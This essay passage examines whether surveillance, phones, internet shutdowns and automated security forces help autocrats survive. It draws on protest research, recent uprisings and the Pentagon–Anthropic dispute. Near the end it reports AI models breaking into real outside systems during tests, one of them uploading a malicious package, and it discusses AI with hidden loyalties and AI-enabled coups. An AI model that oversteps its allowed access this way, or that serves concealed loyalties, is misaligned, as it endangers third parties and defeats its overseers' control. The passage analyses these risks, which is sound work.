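The best-known international evidence comes from *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), which uses ratings by country experts to measure digital repression. This includes censorship, internet shutdowns and online manipulation as well as surveillance. Autocracies that used digital repression faced a lower risk of protest, according to an article by the same researchers quoted in Democracy Digest. They also found that governments that increased digital repression tended to use more torture and killing, so it did not replace violence.

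The same article, which Diendan republished as *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, covers 91 dictatorships in power between 2000 and 2017. The 37 that collapsed had significantly lower levels of digital repression on average than those that survived.

This may only mean that secure regimes buy more technology. Suppose that there are 100 autocracies and that surveillance has no effect at all. Half of them are rich and strong, and 20% of these will fall in the next 20 years. The other half are poor and weak, and 60% of these will fall. If 40 of the strong regimes and 10 of the weak ones buy surveillance, the results look like this:

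| | Regimes that buy surveillance | Regimes that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 of 40 fall | 2 of 10 fall |
| Weak | 6 of 10 fall | 24 of 40 fall |
| All | 14 of 50 fall (28%) | 26 of 50 fall (52%) |

Regimes that buy surveillance technology fall about half as often as those that don't, although the surveillance has protected none of them. Researchers can partly account for other differences between the two groups by comparing regimes of similar wealth and age, but they can't easily measure everything that makes a ruler secure, such as how loyal his generals are.

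Timing can mislead in the same way, because a dictatorship that fell in 2002 had no chance to buy the facial recognition available to one that lasted until 2017. Experts may also rate a government's digital repression higher because they can see that it has kept control.

If governments buy surveillance when they feel threatened, as Chinese police did, it will look less useful than it is, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Better data may help. Feldstein's (2026) *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* scores countries from 2004 to 2024 separately on how much digital repression they use and how much they are capable of. Researchers could then compare governments with the same capacity, some of which use that capacity much more than others.

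Several rulers with modern surveillance have fallen anyway. Omar al-Bashir's intelligence service in Sudan bought spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team in 2012, and he was overthrown in 2019. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh spent heavily on equipment to intercept phone calls and internet traffic but lost power in 2024. In both countries the army refused to defend the ruler against protesters. These cases show that surveillance doesn't guarantee a regime's survival, though it could still make regimes somewhat safer.

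The evidence on local unrest is stronger. Facial recognition probably reduced unrest in the Chinese prefectures where police bought it. But most local unrest in China is about grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land, and few of the people involved are trying to bring down the government. All the prefectures also belong to one regime, which hasn't fallen, so comparing them can't show whether the software made its fall less likely. The comparison also can't show what would happen in a national crisis, because police can concentrate on one troubled city much more easily than on 20 at once.

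Comparing whole countries would answer the question more directly, but regimes fall so rarely that a modest effect would be hard to see. For example, a study might compare 30 autocracies that have advanced surveillance with 30 similar ones that don't, with a new autocracy replacing each one that falls. If surveillance cut a regime's chance of falling in any year from 4% to 3%, we would expect 9 regimes to fall in the first group over ten years and 12 in the second. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of three. The expected gap would take about 90 years to reach twice the size of the typical random variation. If surveillance cut the risk from 4% to 1%, seven or eight years would be enough, but only if the two groups were alike in other ways.

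## Phones, the internet and shutdowns

Police can use phones to track people, but phones and the internet can also weaken a ruler in three ways. They can spread news of wrongdoing, such as a video of a minister's yacht, which makes more people angry. They can show people who are already angry that many others are too, so that protesting seems less dangerous. And they can help people coordinate on the day of a protest by telling them where to meet and which streets the police have closed.

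News can also help a ruler if it shows that he is more honest than people thought, and people who learn that their neighbours are content will probably stay at home. Information that helps protesters coordinate is more reliably bad for him. *Communication Technology and Protest*, which analyses mathematical models of these effects, concludes that information about logistics almost always makes protests larger, because it makes taking part easier.

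### Phone coverage in Africa

Much of Africa never had landlines, so a new phone mast could give a village its first quick way to contact people far away. *Liberation Technology*, by Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei in Microeconomic Insights, compares the spread of basic 2G phone coverage between 1998 and 2012 with news reports of protests across the continent. Phone companies usually start in cities, where protests are also more common, so a simple comparison would mislead. Manacorda and Tesei therefore used lightning, which damages masts and slows the spread of coverage. Lightning did not predict protests before mobile phones arrived.

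Manacorda and Tesei found that phones increased protest only during economic downturns. When a country's growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. The effect was larger in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the press. They attribute about half of the effect to information and half to coordination.

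Phones may help armed groups too. *Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) divided Africa into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and checked whether squares with phone coverage in 2007 had more armed conflict in 2008. A typical square without coverage had about a 1% chance of conflict. Coverage raised this by half a percentage point to nearly three points, depending on the statistical model. Pierskalla and Hollenbach suggest that phones help rebel leaders monitor their fighters and time attacks by scattered groups.

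These results may partly reflect which attacks journalists hear about. If 100 attacks happened in areas with phone coverage and 100 in areas without it, and newspapers reported 60 of the attacks in covered areas but only 30 of the others, phones would appear to double the violence. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, tested this by comparing news reports with American military records of nearly all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. News agencies were more likely to report attacks in places with phone coverage. Phone coverage was associated with more violence in the news reports, but not in the military records.

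Weidmann also reasoned that journalists would hear about a massacre with or without phones, so reporting bias should matter less for the deadliest attacks. In the African data, the apparent effect of phones did shrink as attacks became deadlier. Much of Pierskalla and Hollenbach's result may therefore come from reporting bias. In Iraq, insurgent violence fell as phone coverage spread.

Manacorda and Tesei's finding also relies on news reports, but it is more secure. Surveys in which Africans said whether they had protested gave very similar results without relying on journalists. And if phones had only made protests easier to report, the effect would presumably have appeared in good years too, but it appeared only in bad ones.

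### Russia's VK and the spread of 3G

Social media might do more than basic phones, because one person can reach thousands. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines the role of VK, a social network similar to Facebook, in the Russian protests that followed fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from St Petersburg State University. The first users were mostly his fellow students, whose friends and relatives at home then joined. VK therefore got an early start in cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there, but not in cities that had sent more a few years earlier or later.

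Enikolopov and colleagues used these differences to estimate that 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK seems to have done this by helping people coordinate rather than by turning them against the government, since cities with more VK users, if anything, voted more for the ruling party. Protests were also smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, which suggests coordination mattered because people could read about the fraud on either network but needed to be on the same one to organise together.

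Enikolopov and colleagues' *Online Corrigendum* (2023) reports that 58 of the study's 625 cities had the wrong map coordinates. The errors affected two control variables, the distances to Moscow and St Petersburg. With the correct distances, the link between Durov's fellow students and later VK use almost vanished. A standard measure of the link's strength, which researchers usually want to be at least 10, fell from 11 to 0.7.

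Enikolopov and colleagues call this a technical problem, because the two distances are so similar that they are hard to separate statistically. That may not be the whole explanation, because in the corrected figures, among cities equally far from Moscow, those nearer St Petersburg had clearly more VK users. The two distances together therefore seem to capture something real. Enikolopov and colleagues got the original result again when they used driving distances instead. Cities that sent more students in Durov's years still had more protests with the corrected distances, but it is less certain that VK was the reason.

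3G networks made mobile internet fast enough to watch and share videos easily on a phone. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G's spread with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In the average region, 39% of the population gained 3G coverage over the decade. This lowered the share of people with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would lower it by about 6 points. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021), the decade's expansion lowered approval of government about as much as a 2.2-point rise in unemployment would.

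The effect depended on what people could read. Where the government controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone, 3G lowered approval by more than average. Where the government censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval, even though it brought just as many people online. In eight of the least corrupt countries, including Denmark and Switzerland, it raised approval. The spread of 2G, which was of little use for reading news, did not lower approval nearly as much as 3G did, and may have raised it slightly. Basic phones therefore probably helped people who were already discontented to organise, while 3G made more people discontented.

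The result on censorship suggests that a ruler who censors the internet can build fast networks and enjoy their economic benefits without becoming less popular. But Guriev and colleagues relied on what people told interviewers. Governments that censor the internet also tend to frighten people, so some people who learned about corruption online may not have told interviewers about it. The fall in approval was also modest, and a ruler can survive being a little less popular.

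### Crowds without organisations

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who took part in many of the protests she studied, argues that easy coordination has a hidden drawback. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), she compares recent movements with the American civil rights movement. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, loudspeakers and sandwiches for about 250,000 people. The work was tedious, but it taught them to settle arguments and trust each other. It also showed the government that they could organise further action.

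Protesters who occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul in 2013 had a library, a clinic and regular food deliveries within days, mostly arranged online. But when the government offered to talk, nobody had the authority to negotiate for them or to decide when to leave. The police cleared the park about two weeks into the occupation. Tufekci says such movements often suffer from a "tactical freeze", in which they keep repeating the tactic that first brought people together because they have no accepted way of choosing a new one.

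If she is right, a government should worry less about a crowd of 100,000 now than in 1963, because the crowd is weaker evidence of an organisation behind it. Her argument fits the falling success of unarmed movements since the 1990s. Weak organisation matters less, though, if a ruler falls before his opponents need to hold out.

### What a ruler loses by cutting the internet

According to *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (Hamid, 2026), governments and companies have turned the protesters' tools into a system of surveillance since the Arab uprisings of 2011. An early hint of this came in Syria, where the government lifted a long-standing ban on Facebook in February 2011, a month before the country's own uprising began. Activists suspected that the government wanted to see who their friends were.

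A government that leaves the internet on can watch its opponents, but they can also use it to organise. If it cuts them off, it loses much of its information about them. The political scientist Anita Gohdes studied this choice in *Repression Technology* (2020). She used software to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the Syrian government between June 2013 and April 2015 into targeted killings and indiscriminate ones, such as deaths from shelling. The share of killings that were targeted was higher where people had better internet access than where they had little or none.

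Blackouts can also hide deaths from the people who count them. Gohdes allowed for this by using the overlap between several monitoring groups' lists to estimate how many deaths none of them had recorded. But she could not randomize the shutdowns. An army about to shell a town may cut its connections first, or the shells may destroy them, so some of the pattern may reflect where the army was attacking. In an earlier study, Gohdes found that nationwide blackouts in Syria coincided with unusually heavy killing by the government. This suggests that the government used blackouts as part of its offensives.

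Shutdowns have become common. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Some covered a whole country and others a single district. They often happened during protests, fighting, elections or school exams.

A ruler who cuts the internet loses information, stops card payments, deliveries and much office work, and may push people into the streets. Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access on 28 January 2011, three days into the uprising, and restored it on 2 February. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the blackout spread the protests to more parts of Cairo, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. But organisers had already called for huge protests that day, so many of these people might have gone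 out anyway.

Other rulers have had mixed results. Sheikh Hasina cut off Bangladesh's internet for several days in July 2024, shortly before her army abandoned her. Alexander Lukashenko did the same in Belarus for three days in August 2020, and his police stayed loyal. A shutdown might help a ruler by keeping crowds small enough that soldiers keep obeying, but there are too few cases here to tell how often this happens.

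### Nepal and Madagascar

In the summer of 2025, young Nepalis were sharing pictures of politicians' children with designer clothes and on foreign holidays. On 4 September the government ordered 26 platforms blocked, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered under new rules. TikTok had registered, so it stayed available, and many people got round the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide which sites a user visits.

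On 8 September thousands of people marched on parliament in Kathmandu to protest against corruption and the ban. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds burned parliament and many other government buildings, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army took control of the streets that evening but did not try to keep him in office. More than 70 people died in all.

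The ban came too late to stop the pictures from spreading and hardly disrupted coordination. It also gave millions of people the same new complaint on the same day. The shootings probably did more than the ban to bring down the government, since the largest and most destructive crowds came out after the government had restored the platforms.

The aftermath was a partial exception to Tufekci's argument. More than 100,000 people joined a group on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers, where they debated who should lead the country and voted for Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. After talks between the army, the president and representatives of the protesters, she became interim prime minister on 12 September, with an election due in March 2026. Anyone with a link could vote in the poll, including people abroad, so it was hardly a fair election. But a movement only days old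 had agreed on a candidate, partly because the government had already fallen and the army was willing to listen.

Protests began in Madagascar on 25 September over constant power and water cuts. Organisers mainly used Facebook, and they borrowed a pirate flag from a Japanese comic, as protesters in Nepal had done. Only about a fifth of the population used the internet, so most people must have heard about the protests in other ways. The United Nations said at least 22 people had died in the first few days, which the government disputed.

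President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government, but the protests continued. On 11 October an elite army unit called CAPSAT urged soldiers to refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowds. Rajoelina fled the country, and on 14 October Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT took power. Facebook helps explain how the protests began, but not why CAPSAT changed sides. CAPSAT had also helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, when most people in Madagascar had never been online.

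Tufekci's warning fits Madagascar better than Nepal. The young organisers had no way to stop the colonel from taking over their victory. When he chose a prime minister a week later, they complained that he had not consulted them.

### Iran's blackout

In Iran the security forces stayed loyal to the government. On 28 December 2025 shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops after the currency fell to a record low, and over the next eleven days protests spread across the country. On the evening of 8 January, as huge crowds filled the streets of many cities, the government cut off the internet and most phone calls. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, found that traffic had fallen to around 1% of its usual level.

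That night and the next, security forces shot protesters in cities all over Iran. The government later put the death toll at 3,117. By February the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed more than 7,000 deaths, and some estimates were far higher. The Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia and the police carried out their orders, and no sizeable unit is known to have joined the protesters. Within days the streets were mostly quiet.

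The blackout and the worst of the shooting began on the same evening, so nobody can separate their effects. The blackout made it harder for people to gather again, warn each other or find out whether other cities were still protesting. It also delayed news of the killings. But fear of being shot would have kept many people at home even if their phones had worked. In November 2019, Iran had also cut off the internet for about a week while killing hundreds of people who were protesting against higher petrol prices.

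NetBlocks estimated that the blackout cost the economy more than $37 million a day. At that rate, 20 days would cost about $740 million, or roughly 0.2% of Iran's annual output. A shutdown that long would ruin many online shops, but a ruler who thinks he might otherwise lose power would readily accept the loss. Cost probably deters long shutdowns, or shutdowns over minor protests, more than it deters one in a real crisis.

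Some Iranians stayed online through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Owning a terminal was illegal, but smugglers had brought in tens of thousands, and SpaceX waived its fees during the blackout. The government jammed the signal in places, and police searched homes for dishes. Many of the videos that reached the outside world were sent over Starlink. But even 50,000 terminals would be only about one for every 1,800 Iranians, so Starlink could get news of wrongdoing out of the country but could not help most protesters coordinate.

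Satellite service may become harder to block as ordinary phones gain the ability to connect without a dish. But it depends on a few companies, which may cut users off for their own reasons, as SpaceX did to Russian forces in February 2026.

### Making shutdowns cheaper

Governments are trying to make shutdowns less damaging to themselves. Iran has spent more than a decade building a national network so that banks, hospitals and government offices can work without the global internet. In January 2026 the authorities restored some of these domestic services well before they let most people back onto foreign sites.

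Russia has gone further with messaging. Since September 2025, sellers have had to install the state-backed app Max on every new phone. Max lacks the end-to-end encryption that keeps WhatsApp messages private, and its rules allow it to share data with the authorities. In February 2026 the government blocked WhatsApp, which had tens of millions of Russian users. Officials have also repeatedly cut off mobile internet in many regions, saying that Ukrainian drones use it to navigate. During these cuts, phones can still reach approved services, including Max, banks and taxi apps.

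This comes close to the ideal tool for the ruler in Dragu and Lupu's model, since it helps the police more than organisers. It also avoids the choice Gohdes described, because the government can keep its opponents off foreign apps and still read what people write on the approved one. It works less well if people know the government can read their messages and say nothing important there. Russia has had no mass uprising since it introduced Max, so the app is untested in a crisis.

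Protesters have some alternatives. Bitchat, an app released in 2025, passes messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth, without the internet. Nepalis downloaded it nearly 50,000 times on the day of the shootings. In Uganda the opposition leader Bobi Wine urged supporters to install it before the election of January 2026. The government cut off the internet two days before the vote, and President Yoweri Museveni won a seventh term. Bluetooth reaches only tens of metres, so such apps work well inside a dense crowd but badly between cities. Police can also join the crowd and use the app themselves.

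There is less evidence on what AI does for protesters. During Kenya's protests against tax rises in June 2024, a developer built a chatbot that answered questions about the long and technical finance bill, and others built one that listed corruption cases against politicians. President William Ruto withdrew the bill after protesters stormed parliament, but nobody has measured whether the chatbots led anyone to protest.

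AI can also make true news easier to deny. At the end of December 2025, a video from Tehran showed a man sitting in the road in front of police on motorcycles. Someone used AI to sharpen a blurry still from the video, and government supporters cited the resulting flaws as proof that the scene was fake.

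## Replacing soldiers and police with machines

Iran's rulers survived the protests of January 2026 because their security forces obeyed them. Madagascar's president fell in 2025 because an elite unit disobeyed him. Soldiers can bring down a ruler by failing to defend him or by removing him themselves, and machines that always obeyed him would protect him from both.

### The danger from a ruler's own guards

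A force strong enough to protect a ruler can also depose him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The military played a part in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008, according to figures that Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite.

Many rulers choose officers for their loyalty, often from their own family, region or religious group. In *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, Paine contrasts these personal armies with professional ones, which are better at putting down revolts. But professional officers have less reason to save the ruler, because a new government would probably need them too. Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak let his officers run profitable businesses. In 2011 they let him fall and kept the businesses, and two years later they overthrew his elected successor.

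An army can also gain from a ruler's dependence on it without taking power. Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that only the military can defeat mass, organised and potentially violent opposition. A dictator who faces such opposition therefore has to give the army much of what it asks for, such as more independence or a say in policy. The army can threaten to intervene if he goes back on these concessions.

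Svolik concludes that the military is most likely to intervene in politics when the threat from the population is moderate. A ruler who faces little opposition can keep his army weak. One who faces a great deal will usually meet the army's demands, so it has no need to overthrow him. A ruler who faces a moderate threat needs the army enough to arm it well but may gamble on refusing its demands. Svolik's data on past interventions support this pattern.

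Foreign enemies can make an army more loyal. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) points out that officers who overthrow a government then have to face its enemies themselves. Suppose a coup would succeed 60% of the time. If an invader would then defeat the new government half the time, the plotters' chance of ending up in power falls from 60% to 30%, which makes loyalty more attractive.

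This works best when the enemy would treat the officers as badly as the ruler. Protesters often cheer soldiers who change sides, so officers facing an unarmed crowd may not have to defeat anyone.

The secret police pose a similar problem. *Preventive Repression* (2018) analyses how they can use a ruler's reliance on them to gain political influence at his expense.

### What machines would change

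Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. First, they could overthrow it, or let someone else do so, if it did too much harm to them or to the part of the population they come from. Second, they can refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole units. Automation would weaken both restraints. A government that recruits soldiers from a region has a reason to treat that region decently, and it would lose that reason if robots replaced those soldiers.

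Forethought adds that designers could build an entire force to obey one person. A ruler has to win and keep the loyalty of human soldiers, but he could copy obedient software onto every machine he owned. He also would not have to choose between loyalty and competence, since software that obeys only him could fight as well as software that obeys the law.

A country could end up with such a force without anyone planning a dictatorship. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should come first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Rulers may also want such machines even without a foreign threat. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if people can control them, do not take bribes, build their own following or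 object on principle.

A ruler could eventually replace his closest allies with machines too. Forethought finds this alarming because nobody would be left to restrain him. But this prospect also gives his allies a reason not to help him. A general who expects machines to make him unnecessary has good reason to delay buying them, or to remove the ruler while he still can.

AI that reliably follows orders would not solve this problem, because a perfectly obedient army of machines would make a coup by its commander easier, even though the machines themselves would never revolt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control advanced AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.

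### Two thousand supervisors

Suppose one person can supervise 50 machines and one technician can maintain 20. A force of 100,000 machines then needs 2,000 supervisors and 5,000 technicians. Running all the machines day and night would take about 8,000 supervisors working in shifts, but a ruler could keep most of the machines in storage until he needed them.

The ruler could afford to pay 2,000 supervisors well. If he used to pay 100,000 soldiers $5,000 a year each, his wage bill was $500 million a year. A tenth of that would pay each supervisor $25,000, five times a soldier's wage, and leave $450 million a year for machines and technicians. He could also choose supervisors who would lose everything if he fell, and watch them closely.

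Refusal would also do the ruler less harm. A soldier who changes sides usually takes his rifle with him, but if a supervisor refuses to act, the ruler may be able to give the machines to someone else. If 200 of the 2,000 supervisors refused, the other 1,800 would have about 56 machines each. Even if half refused, the rest could try to run 100 each, though probably not very well. If half the soldiers in a human army refused, the ruler would lose half his force and might have to fight the soldiers who left.

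But the same 2,000 people could be more dangerous as plotters. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Three battalions might have 1,800 soldiers. If each supervisor controlled 50 machines, 36 supervisors would control a force of that size. Each group is 1.8% of its army, but 36 people can meet and plan in private more easily than 1,800.

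This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most soldiers in a coup never join the plot and only follow the orders of a few officers. Sometimes they refuse, though, which can save a ruler. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Many conscripts heard de Gaulle on transistor radios telling them not to obey the generals. Large numbers refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. De Gaulle's appeal would have had no effect on machines that obeyed whoever held the controls.

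A ruler could require a central office to approve any large movement of machines. Thirty-six supervisors could then do little on their own, but the people in the central office would become much more powerful. Adding a second office to check the first would help only if the two did not conspire. Rulers have long used rival armies and police forces to check each other, so the method can work, but it takes more people and makes the force slower to act.

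Replacing soldiers with machines and 2,000 supervisors would probably make a ruler safer from popular uprisings. The supervisors would have fewer relatives in the crowd, might see it only on a screen, and could not easily defect with their weapons. The change might not make him safer from coups, which are the more common danger.

### How far automation has gone

Since the 1980s, many warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a human deciding to fire. A missile approaching a ship is fairly easy to recognise, but a machine policing a city would have to make harder distinctions, such as whether a man is holding a gun or an umbrella.

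In Ukraine, software can steer some attack drones through the last part of their flight once an operator has chosen the target, so jamming no longer stops them. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had taken a Russian position and several prisoners using only drones and ground robots. People still operated those machines remotely. The American military has used advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran but says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

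Removing the pilot does not always reduce the number of staff by much. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Many of them watched and analysed its video, which software can now do much more cheaply, but others repaired, armed and launched the aircraft. Large armed drones are still far from the ratio of 50 machines to one supervisor, though small ones may be closer.

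Police have automated surveillance much more than arrests. Several Chinese cities have tried patrol robots, usually with human officers nearby. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot, but an officer controlled the robot remotely. No country appears to have replaced a large share of its police or soldiers with machines that can operate on their own.

Killing people is also easier to automate than most police work. A drone can shoot a protester, but it cannot search a flat, take someone to prison or persuade a frightened witness to talk. A ruler who automated only his weapons would still need human police for quiet arrests. Without them, he would have to use deadly force against people he would otherwise have detained, which could turn a manageable protest into a much larger one.

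### Who could still stop the machines

Engineers and suppliers could refuse to help a ruler who relies on machines. The machines need spare parts, software updates and computer chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. When American contractors left Afghanistan in 2021, the government's aircraft soon became hard to keep flying. A ruler whose police robots came from abroad would have a similar weakness.

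But this kind of refusal usually works slowly. Soldiers who will not shoot can bring down a government overnight, whereas a robot can keep working after its manufacturer cancels the contract. A ruler could stockpile parts and run AI models on his own computers. Anyone can download some capable models, and their developers cannot take back the copies. A supplier has much more power if the machines depend on a service it can switch off, as Russian troops discovered when SpaceX blocked their use of Starlink. A careful ruler would avoid such services if he could.

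Forethought expects advanced AI and robots to eventually do the engineers' work as well, which would greatly weaken this objection. Until then, the ruler would still depend on engineers, but he might have time to replace those who refused.

Sabotage could work faster, because thousands of machines with the same software might all make the same mistake at once, unlike human soldiers. Forethought warns that hackers who found a common flaw could disable some of a country's military machines and take over others. It presents this as a route to a coup, but a foreign government or a resistance movement might use the same flaw against a dictator. In January 2022, Belarusian hackers attacked the state railway's computers, hoping to slow the arrival of Russian troops before the invasion of Ukraine. They disrupted online ticket sales, but it is unclear whether they delayed any soldiers.

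A ruler could use several kinds of machine with different software, so that one flaw would not affect all of them, but he would then need more suppliers and technicians. AI can also help his experts find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The side with the better AI would gain more, and a government would usually have more money than its domestic opponents.

The ruler would also have to trust the people who controlled the software. A general has power because thousands of soldiers are used to obeying him, and the head of a software team could have the same power if the machines obeyed that team's instructions. Most rulers could not read the code themselves. Forethought warns that developers could give AI systems hidden loyalties, so that the systems appeared to serve the state while serving someone else.

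A ruler could hire a second team to check the first team's work, and perhaps use AI to check both, but he would have to trust whoever supplied that AI. This is the guardianship dilemma again, with programmers in place of officers. Unlike generals, programmers usually have no troops of their own before the machines are ready, so a ruler might find it easier to control them early on, while human soldiers could still arrest them.

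Finally, the machines might not obey. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in these cases.

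These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet fully control advanced models, but they give little reason to think an army of machines would refuse to repress people. The models went too far in carrying out their tasks rather than rejecting them. A police robot with the same fault might fire on a crowd when its commander only wanted to clear the street.

The incidents also raise doubts about machines that are supposed to refuse illegal orders. Such a machine has to recognise what is happening. If it mistakes a massacre for a training exercise, its rules may not protect anyone.

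A ruler might accept some recklessness if he thought the alternative was losing power. He would be less willing to accept machines that might turn on him. He could not easily test for this, because machines that behaved well in exercises might behave differently in a crisis. Human soldiers pose the same problem, but rulers have thousands of years of experience with them and very little with AI.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

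In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that all his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare. Anthropic, a supplier to the department, refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

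In late February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Defense Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude companies whose products might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in court that the department had contradicted itself by calling the company a security risk while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

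Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail.

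Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

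Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". This argument is reasonable because elected civilians control the armed forces in a democracy, and voters cannot remove the head of a company that vetoes a military operation. Soldiers could also die if a model stopped working during a battle.

But a model that stops halfway through an operation differs from a contract that rules out certain uses in advance. In the San Francisco case, the government first relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, but later backed away from it. Lin found it undisputed that the company had no such access once the model was running in a national security system. Anthropic's influence therefore came from how it trained the model and what it agreed to sell.

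That influence did not last long. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other AI systems. This suggests that the department needed Anthropic for months but could replace it in well under a year. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Their objections would restrain a government more if enough of them were willing to stop work, because the government could not then turn to their employers instead.

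One dispute in a democracy cannot show what a dictator would do. He would probably be even less willing to buy machines with limits he could not remove, and his courts would be less likely to rule against him. Anthropic was able to sue the government, criticise it publicly and win one of its two cases, but the owners of a company that tried this in an autocracy might go to prison.

### Possible safeguards

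Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. In principle, a machine that rejected illegal orders would fit a contract allowing "any lawful use". But it is hard to decide what is lawful during a crisis, when a president and a court may give opposite answers. Military commanders also have good reason to worry about a machine that makes legal judgments during a battle.

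Requiring machines to obey the law would protect people much less in an established autocracy, where the ruler can change the law. If he makes protest a crime and authorises the police to shoot protesters, a law-abiding machine may shoot them. Forethought wrote its safeguards mainly for democracies, although some of the principles apply elsewhere.

Governments could also divide control of the machines, so that no single person could direct enough of them to stage a coup. Orders might need approval from several senior officials, and perhaps from a judge. But a dictator can usually dismiss everyone whose approval he needs. Dividing control protects the public only if some of those who must approve an order do not owe their jobs to the person giving it.

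Forethought wants armies to use AI from several independent developers as well. One developer would then find it harder to gain secret control of the whole force, and one flaw would be less likely to affect every machine. But each supplier would also be easier to replace, so a government could drop a company that refused to help with mass surveillance. A law that imposed the same limits on every supplier would avoid this problem, as long as the government could not repeal or ignore it.

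*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. A leader who seized power in one country would then depend on other countries for new equipment. Those countries could cut off supplies, but the shortage might take years to become serious.

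Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. It still thinks they would reduce the danger, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and because other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. This resistance would matter most while the government still needed human soldiers to enforce its decisions, so the protections would have to be in place before machines replaced those soldiers.

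## Ruling without needing the population's taxes or work

A ruler whose machines could put down any revolt would still need electricity, spare parts and money to run them. Today rulers get these from other people's work, directly or through taxes, so workers and taxpayers can restrain a ruler even if they could never defeat his soldiers.

### Taxes, strikes and broken promises

Historians have traced representative government in England and France partly to kings who needed taxes and had to bargain for them. Scholars disagree about whether the same happens elsewhere. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) describes one study which found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to merchants after oil was discovered. Another found that Jordanians demanded more say in government when foreign aid fell in the 1980s. But the political scientist John Waterbury argued that heavy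 taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts without leading to demands for democracy.

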